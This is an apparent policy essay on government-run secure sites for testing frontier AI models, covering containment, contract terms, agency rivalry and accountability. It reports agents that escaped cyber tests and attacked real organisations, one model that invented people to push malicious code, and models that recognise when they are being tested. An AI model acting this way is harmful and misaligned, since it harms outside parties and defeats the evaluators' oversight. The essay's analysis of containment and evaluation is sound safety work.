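Examiners also need to stop a model from doing harm while they test it. In 2026 several models attacked real organisations during cyber tests.

The largest known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that the agents responsible had broken out of one of its internal cyber tests. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

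Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Help Net Security attributes this to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet.

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, had a similar failure. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. It did this through a basic weakness, without needing a sophisticated escape.

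UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
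| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the material it left. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

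UK AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within about an hour. It identified several causes:

- The exercise was very hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules.
- Nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.
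- No monitoring system was watching the test as it ran.

UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had run the agents without any network restrictions. He thought the attacks on real targets were entirely to be expected, given that the filters were off as well.

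### Whether an air gap would have prevented this

An air gap would almost certainly have prevented all of these attacks from reaching outsiders, but the test site would not have needed to be government-run, because a private tester can disconnect a network just as well. UK AISI is a government body, and its own choice of settings caused its incident.

The Irregular case is the best argument for physically isolating a test site rather than relying on software settings. A site with no outside connection has no firewall that someone could misconfigure without noticing. The trouble at Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, so a government site would have helped only if OpenAI had run the test there. Developers test unfinished models constantly, and moving all of this testing to a government site would mean moving much of their research.

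A full air gap also requires the model's weights to be at the site. An agent under test consists of a model, which produces text, and a separate computer that carries out the commands in that text. Examiners can cut that computer off from the internet while the model keeps running at the company, but they still need a line to carry text between the two, though it can be narrow and closely monitored. If examiners want no outside connection at all, the model has to run inside the site, so the company must deliver its weights. Containment is therefore a better reason to have a testing site that holds weights than most of the tests themselves are.

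A model being tested at such a site could attack the site. UK AISI's Zero Energy exercise, which simulates a company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, gives some idea of the danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access than UK AISI had intended, so a well-guarded site should be much harder to attack. But a state facility might hold several companies' weights and classified questions, so its designers would need to treat every model under test as a possible intruder and keep the test machines separate from everything else.

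### What isolation costs in realism

UK AISI left internet access on in July so that agents could download tools as a human hacker would. An isolated site can store copies of common tools and documentation, but it can't easily replace the millions of real people and organisations that an agent might try to deceive.

Isolation interferes less with tests of what a model can do. Mathur quotes UK AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying that it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. The two Astra models still succeeded in all 23 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429. Tests of that length fit easily into the 30 days that companies may offer the government.

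The exercise was also unrealistic because the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons, and nobody responded to the attack. An internet connection would not have fixed most of these faults, which came from the cost and difficulty of building a convincing imitation of a company. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

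Isolation does more to undermine tests of what a model will choose to do, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. It concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. A model could recognise a test even more easily at an air-gapped government site. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it.

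A company can build more convincing tests from its own records. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agents and had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. A second model compared each continuation with the original and tried to pick the real one. It chose Astra's 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks. Apollo's figures come from a different kind of test and are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. The records contain employees' conversations and company code, which OpenAI would probably be reluctant to send to a government site. Examiners may therefore get better results studying a model's ordinary behaviour at the company, and using the isolated site to find out what it can do in an attack.

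## How access could be tied to contracts and safety criteria

An isolated site is useful only if developers bring their models to it. Unless Congress compels them to, the government has to offer something in return. It could attach conditions to land and permits, as President Biden's order did, or to government contracts, protection from spies, and access to the site.

### Three bargains

The government could make testing by examiners at the secure facility a condition of buying a model. This needs little justification, since careful buyers inspect goods before paying. But the condition would cover only the models that developers choose to sell to the government. A developer could submit an older model for government use and release its newest one to the public untested.

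In a hosting bargain, the state guards a developer's weights only if the developer meets safety criteria, which might include testing each model for dangerous abilities before the developer's own staff use it. This would appeal to a developer that fears foreign spies and can't build an SL5 site itself. But a careless developer's weights are as valuable to a thief as a careful one's, and probably easier to steal, so turning that developer away leaves the public exposed to the theft that the site is meant to prevent. The state could avoid this problem by storing weights for any developer and applying the criteria only to those that want to run their models there.

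A contract could give outside auditors access to the site if they pass background checks, declare their financial interests and promise confidentiality. Government background checks can take months, much longer than a 30-day test, so auditors would need clearance well before a model arrived. Officials could also use vetting to keep out critics. The contract can make this harder by listing the grounds for refusal, such as undisclosed foreign ties, and letting rejected auditors appeal.

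### A contract, clause by clause

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use a new model on classified files, and the developer agrees to have it tested at a government site first. The terms below are invented, but each is based on an existing arrangement.

| Question | Term in the hypothetical contract | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | An offer to sell the department any model; the developer's most capable model must also take the test | Facility security clearances |
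| What does the developer hand over? | Encrypted weights, the code to run them and a version that doesn't refuse | Software escrow |
| How long does the test last? | 30 days from the first successful run, with one possible extension of 30 days | Merger reviews |
| What counts as a pass? | A named official accepts the remaining risk in writing | FedRAMP approval of cloud services |
| Who sees the results? | Cleared officials see everything, the developer sees the faults, and the public sees a summary | National-laboratory user agreements |
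| When does the site destroy the weights? | Within 14 days of the decision | Federal guidelines on erasing storage media |
| Who pays for a leak? | The state pays the developer up to $1 billion if the site's copy leaks | The Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents |

A facility security clearance allows a company to handle classified material, but a government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the company for work that requires such access. A testing duty tied to a particular sale would be just as narrow, so the contract also requires testing of the developer's most capable model. Developers would probably resist this term most, because it lets a customer examine a product it hasn't ordered. The contract also needs a rule for updates. A full test after every small revision would be unworkable, but with no retests the developer could pass with one model and supply another.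 A reasonable compromise is to repeat the test after any new training that noticeably changes the model's abilities.

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer only after a stated event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A secure facility could use a similar arrangement, receiving the encrypted weights early while the developer keeps the key until the examiners are ready. Once the developer releases the key, it depends on the site's guards and the state's promises for protection. The contract should therefore list which tests need the weights and have the others run over a remote connection. It should also list the documents that examiners may request, since the Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the government's voluntary programme may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training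 data and internal safety tests.

The length of the test is already disputed. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 requested 90 days of access before release. The final order requests a month. One compromise would be to follow American merger law, under which companies planning a large merger must generally wait 30 days and regulators can extend the wait by asking for more information. In the hypothetical contract, the test period starts when the model first runs properly, because a secure site with fixed software might need weeks to support a new architecture.

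A pass is harder to define for a test of dangerous abilities than for a cloud security review. Under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, an assessor checks a service against published security requirements, an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and other agencies can reuse the work. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks may be what the Defense Department wants to buy, so a test of that ability has no obvious pass mark. The official would have to judge whether the safeguards work and whether the model stays within its instructions. Even if a model attacks no outsiders in 500 independent runs, its true rate of attacks could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, a department that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day might see 60 attacks a day.

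Energy Department laboratories generally let outside scientists use their large instruments free of charge if they publish what they find, while a company that wants to keep its findings secret pays the full cost. By the same logic, a test at public expense should produce at least a public summary. The developer needs enough detail to repair faults, but the government would withhold its secret test questions. The contract also has to limit how many officials see the full results. Edwards reported that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let evaluators from several agencies take part through a joint task force. This brings in more expertise but also increases the number of people who could leak a trade secret.

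Destroying the weights is difficult because a month of testing can leave copies in backups, retrained versions and crash records. Federal guidelines allow a technician to make many encrypted copies unreadable at once by destroying their encryption key. This works only if the site never stored an unencrypted copy. The site should keep the model's hash so that officials can later check whether the developer supplies the same model. If the department needs a working copy for its analysts, it can keep one under a separate hosting contract.

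The clause on leaks has to allow for uncertainty about whether a stolen model came from the site or from the developer's own copy. The developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights in the site's copy and look for them in any stolen version, although a thief who rounded the weights might erase the marks. An agency normally can't promise unlimited compensation, because it may not commit money that Congress hasn't provided. Congress addressed a similar problem for the government's nuclear contractors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government covers their liability for accidents up to a fixed limit. Paying the developer wouldn't help people whom a thief harmed with the model, so the contract couldn't replace strong security.

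### What a contract is worth to a developer

A developer will accept these terms only if it gains more than it gives up. In July 2025, the Defense Department's AI office, CDAO (2025), awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though a developer could receive much less. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the contracts run for two years, so each is worth at most about $100 million a year on average.

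In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion in May 2026. The prospectus for its public share sale lists revenue of $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The table converts each figure to a yearly rate and compares it with the contract.

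| Period | Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate | Whole $200 million ceiling as a share | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.4 billion | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |

At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic would earn the full $200 million in about a day and a half. When the department made the awards, the contract could have supplied a noticeable part of the company's income. Anthropic grew so fast that the contract's value relative to that income fell about twentyfold in roughly a year.

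A delay could easily cost a developer more than the contract pays. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's revenue of $47 billion a year by 10 per cent. If the test delayed the model's release by 30 days, the developer would lose about $390 million in revenue, nearly twice the contract's ceiling. The government would therefore do better to schedule tests while a developer is still preparing a model for release.

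A contract also brings a company benefits beyond payment. Government work can help its staff get security clearances, show cautious customers that its product is secure, and give it access to difficult problems it would never otherwise see. Los Alamos could offer OpenAI all of these. Technology companies evidently value the relationship, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes them pitching safety ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

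The threat of exclusion is stronger because it can affect a developer's sales to other customers. If the Defense Department bars a model from its supply chain, its contractors may have to stop using the model in their defence work. To use invented figures, suppose defence contractors provide 10 per cent of a developer's $47 billion in revenue, and a third of that share depends on defence work. Exclusion would put about $1.6 billion a year at risk, about sixteen times the yearly value of the contract. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

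A single rule for all federal agencies would give the government more leverage than separate contracts, because a developer that failed the test couldn't sell to another department instead. But if the best developer refused the condition, officials would have to drop it or use a worse model.

### NSPM-11

President Trump set out much of the government's buying policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409. The memorandum covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national-security work. It contains parts of both the purchase and hosting bargains but doesn't link them.

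The memorandum required officials to draw up a plan by early September for the computing that these agencies need. The plan should include new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national-security uses, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must also test the systems they adopt, but the memorandum does not require developers to bring their models to the test range before a sale. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", which leaves little time for long tests.

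The memorandum also contains Trump's order to help companies improve data-centre security. A hosting bargain would make that help depend on meeting safety criteria, but the memorandum sets none.

Its firmest conditions protect the government's freedom to use what it buys. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University reported that an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traced this rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The rule has an obvious military purpose, but it could slow an urgent repair. If a developer discovered that its model was deceiving users, it would need official approval before materially changing the government's version. A contract could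 set a deadline of a few days for officials to test and approve such a repair.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. The testing exception matters because a government that cut all ties with a developer might lose its chance to examine the developer's next model.

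### CAISI's purchasing work and the White House accord

Civilian agencies have begun to connect testing with purchases. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try and obtain AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the agreement covers methods for testing models before use and measuring their performance afterwards. CAISI will choose benchmarks and carry out hands-on testing, MeriTalk reports in *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

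The agreement between GSA and CAISI is the closest thing to a purchase bargain outside defence, but it mainly covers how well models work in an office. The agencies want to measure performance, security and functionality in their employees' everyday tasks. A model could do well on all of these and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI has the staff to look for such abilities, and GSA could make testing for them a condition of sale, but the announced agreement doesn't do so.

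The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals more with danger than with purchasing. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

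Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor. Federal buyers could make the promise more useful by asking for proof of an audit before signing a contract and by setting minimum qualifications for the auditor. This would combine the purchase bargain with the auditors' bargain without new legislation, and a developer that broke its promise would at least lose a sale.

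### Anthropic's dispute over contract terms

A developer that brings its own conditions to a contract can be excluded from a department's supply chain, as happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally excluded the company on 3 March 2026 under two separate laws. The California court that ruled for Anthropic in August considered only one of them.

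On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges had to decide only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this reasonable. It held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

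The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court concluded that they had acted because the company rejected a contract term. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflicting California ruling make a different result more likely than usual. The firm also asks whether a haulage company that refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a supply-chain risk.

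The court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's power to interfere with a model in use. It also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Moving the weights to a government building would therefore not have settled the dispute, because the model might still have refused instructions on machines the department controlled.

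Developers may decide that writing safety limits into a government contract is risky. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials might use the same designation power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A developer with little government business might stay away, leaving the state no contract through which to require a test.

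### When the criteria serve the buyer

A department that both buys models and sets the safety criteria may start to treat obedience as safety. Suppose examiners ask a model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. An examiner worried about terrorism wants it to refuse, while a military buyer might want it to help. If both use the same criteria, the buyer can count the refusal as a fault even though it shows that a safeguard works.

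The government's existing criteria mix different aims. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Accuracy matters to every user, but people disagree about what is neutral, and testing for either would not show whether a model can attack a power grid. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

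The Defense Department has a legitimate interest in reliability. Soldiers need to know before an operation whether a model will refuse an order, and many people would rather have elected officials than company executives decide which lawful operations go ahead. That is a reason for the department not to buy an unsuitable model, but it isn't evidence that the model endangers the public.

Contracts could use two separate lists of criteria. The first would cover danger to outsiders, such as help with weapons or attacks on other people's computers, and would apply equally to every developer. The second would cover what a particular department needs. Publishing the first list would let outsiders see whether it included political demands, although *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the government's current testing process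 are confidential. Access to secure hosting would depend only on the first list, so a developer whose model refused a military task could lose the sale but still keep the model's weights at the site.

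## Who should run the facility and who should check them

Even with a published list of dangers, somebody has to decide whether a particular model is too good at hacking or too likely to help with a weapon. American officials argued for much of 2026 over which agency should decide. Their dispute is the best evidence of how different operators might behave, although much of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources.

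### Five possible operators

The candidates differ in what they know, how much they publish and whether they want to use the models themselves.

| Operator | Secure sites today | Strongest subject | Own use for frontier models | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian standards body (CAISI) | Few of its own | Testing models for several kinds of danger | Little | Published findings until June 2026 |
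| An intelligence agency (NSA) | Many | Cyberattack and defence | Spying and protecting networks | Keeps most of its work secret |
| Energy Department laboratories | Several, including nuclear weapons sites | Nuclear weapons; very large computers | Weapons research and other science | Varies by laboratory |
| A research centre under contract | Some | Depends on the centre | Its sponsor's projects | Depends on the sponsor |
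| An international body | None | None yet | None | Depends on its members |

CAISI's main advantage is that developers already work with it. But a secure facility needs guards, shielded rooms and cleared technicians, and CAISI would have to borrow or acquire nearly all of these. The NSA has them, and it knows attack methods that civilian examiners may never have seen. The NSA has no comparable record in biology, so if it ran the facility alone, it might do a poor job of testing whether models can help someone make a pathogen, even if its hacking tests were thorough.

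The U.S. Energy Department has the most experience running secret research sites, and its weapons scientists could test a model's nuclear knowledge without sending their secrets elsewhere. At a Senate hearing in early 2025, one senator credited the department's 17 laboratories with much of the country's technological and military edge, and said this had made them a prime target for spies.

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) depends on federal money, but a contractor manages it. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of these centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The long relationship with one agency is supposed to help a centre keep scarce experts and give objective advice. Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories are themselves FFRDCs, so an "independent centre" may differ less from them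 than the name suggests. The choice of sponsoring agency matters more.

The work can be split among several bodies. An Energy Department laboratory could own and guard the building, examiners from CAISI and the NSA could test the models there, and another body could decide what the results meant. The 2026 dispute was mainly about who would judge the models and who could talk about them in public.

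### How CAISI lost ground to the NSA

In early May 2026, it was still unclear who would lead the testing. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan to have the Pentagon lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local governments. A day later, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times article. Later that month, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported, also from unnamed sources, that the NSA might handle classified testing.

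Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA's director the final say on which models are covered. About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter. They said Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in testing. Some of their colleagues were annoyed that a new group would repeat CAISI's work. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, while David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that excessive testing by any agency could delay new models.

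Later reporting supports the claim about publication. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The motives are less certain, because the accounts of them may come from officials who had lost an argument. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

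The public lost useful information when the reports stopped. CAISI had compared Chinese models with American ones and described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and businesses could consult its findings before adopting those models. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. Budd is a Republican and praised the NSA's expertise in the same letter, so the request was not simply a partisan complaint or an attack on the intelligence agencies.

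A House committee had voted the day before to advance a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill with a section on testing frontier models before release. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't protect its judgement unless it also protected the people in charge. In April the White House had removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting. His replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

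UK AISI, which is also part of a government, published a detailed account of how agents in its own tests attacked outsiders. Civilian testers can evidently publicly admit an embarrassing failure if their government lets them.

### What the government keeps secret

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary testing framework was complete but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials discussed it the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

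One decision did become public. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had told developers the programme would leave out open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI. There may be a good reason for the exclusion, but it is hard to guess, because nobody can withdraw an open model if a test after release goes badly.

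Secrecy is easier to defend for test questions and thresholds than for the review procedure. Developers could train their models on published questions, and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold what American agencies consider a serious weapon. Officials could describe the procedure without revealing either, including how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, how a developer can dispute it and what happens to confidential material afterwards.

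The Next Web argues that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview create a gate that companies can't publicly challenge. This slightly overstates the problem, because a company can refuse the preview and release its model anyway. But the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that officials have other ways to stop a model, and a secret finding could lead them to use one.

On 2 December, Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They didn't name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That omission is reasonable, because a list would help attackers. But the agencies reached their conclusion with the companies involved and published it without the evidence,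 so independent cryptographers can't check it.

An older case shows why outside checking matters. In 2006 NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, approved a method promoted by the NSA for producing the random numbers that encryption needs. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could also hold a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the weakness was deliberate. The researchers could find the problem only because NIST had published the method.

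An outside committee later advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The partnership Budd wants would have the same weakness if CAISI remained too small to disagree with the NSA.

### Setting the standard and judging against it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. If the people who wrote a test have overlooked a kind of attack, they will probably overlook it again when they read the results. The NSA's director must consult CISA and the national cyber director, which gives some protection, but both are part of the government and neither has a veto.

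Developers also can't decline the assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA may assess any model and may or may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, says only the later step of handing over access is voluntary.

The federation's remedy is to put an independent assessor between the developer and the agencies that decide:

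1. The Defense Department would choose qualified FFRDCs as assessors. The federation suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The chosen centre would assess the model with its own cleared staff, in secure rooms that it already has.
3. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

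These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This gives them an advantage over auditors hired by a company. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks this is manageable, since the centres already have contracts, staff and buildings.

Their independence from the government is much weaker. The Defense Department pays all four centres, and the NSA is part of it. The NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work. An Energy Department laboratory or a centre with a civilian sponsor would be more independent, though it might know less about cyberattacks.

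The assessor also needs its own tests. Suppose the NSA's benchmark misses one dangerous model in ten and a centre's tests miss one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in fifty will get past both. If the centre reruns the NSA's benchmark instead, it will make nearly the same mistakes, and about one in ten will still get through.

The agencies keep the final say, so an assessor could disagree with the NSA but not overrule it. The disagreement would matter more if the centre had to send its report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as the NSA. The federation doesn't appear to ask for this, but it would take little extra work.

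The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a covered model early. Early access is valuable, so officials who choose partners without published criteria could use it to reward their friends. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators for tests that companies arrange themselves, because companies now choose their own evaluators.

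### An agency that wants the abilities it tests for

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta notes that this could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving access to a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which models the agency already had. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

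This gives the agency mixed motives when it judges a model. Officials ask the developer of a "covered" model for early access, so an agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it in June, so the agency might well prefer to hold weights itself, whether or not testing requires it.

Software flaws create a sharper conflict. If a model finds a serious flaw during a test, examiners can tell the software's maker, who will fix it, or the NSA can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many people had not installed it by May, when hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack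 and disabled more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

The US government has a procedure in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw. That procedure may not be able to handle a model that finds hundreds of flaws in a week. A testing site could instead report every flaw to the software's maker within a fixed number of days, unless officials outside the NSA approved an exception.

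Excluding the NSA from testing would be a mistake. People who break into networks for a living are good at recognising a dangerous attacker, and months of daily use may reveal abilities that a 30-day test misses. The agency could contribute tests and examiners while someone else made the decision.

Congress separated similar roles in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had both promoted nuclear power and judged the safety of reactors, and critics thought it was too lenient with an industry it was supposed to develop. Congress gave safety to a new regulator, and weapons and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. If the department's laboratories tested AI models, they would have a milder conflict of interest than the NSA, because their scientists mostly want help with research. But they would still be reluctant to lose a model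 they had come to depend on.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump's announcement did not name anyone from CAISI.

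The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role (Financial Express, 2026, *Who is Jay Clayton?*), so its report is due in February 2027. Its committees deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). These duties don't include running a secure facility, but the report could help settle who should run one.

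Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a security matter to be decided in secret by the executive branch, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. Others thought that moving CAISI closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. More money would make CAISI better at testing, but if its staff answered to the White House, the public would have less reason to believe a favourable result.

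The administration has given private auditors a larger role. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the companies that signed its September accord would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company would also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that January date. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role this leaves for government testing. The most obvious one is running tests that use state secrets, which a company's auditor normally can't see.

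### Which check answers which worry

Any operator could misuse a secure facility or run it badly. Different failures need different checks, and the people carrying out some of those checks would need access to secrets.

| Worry | Useful check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
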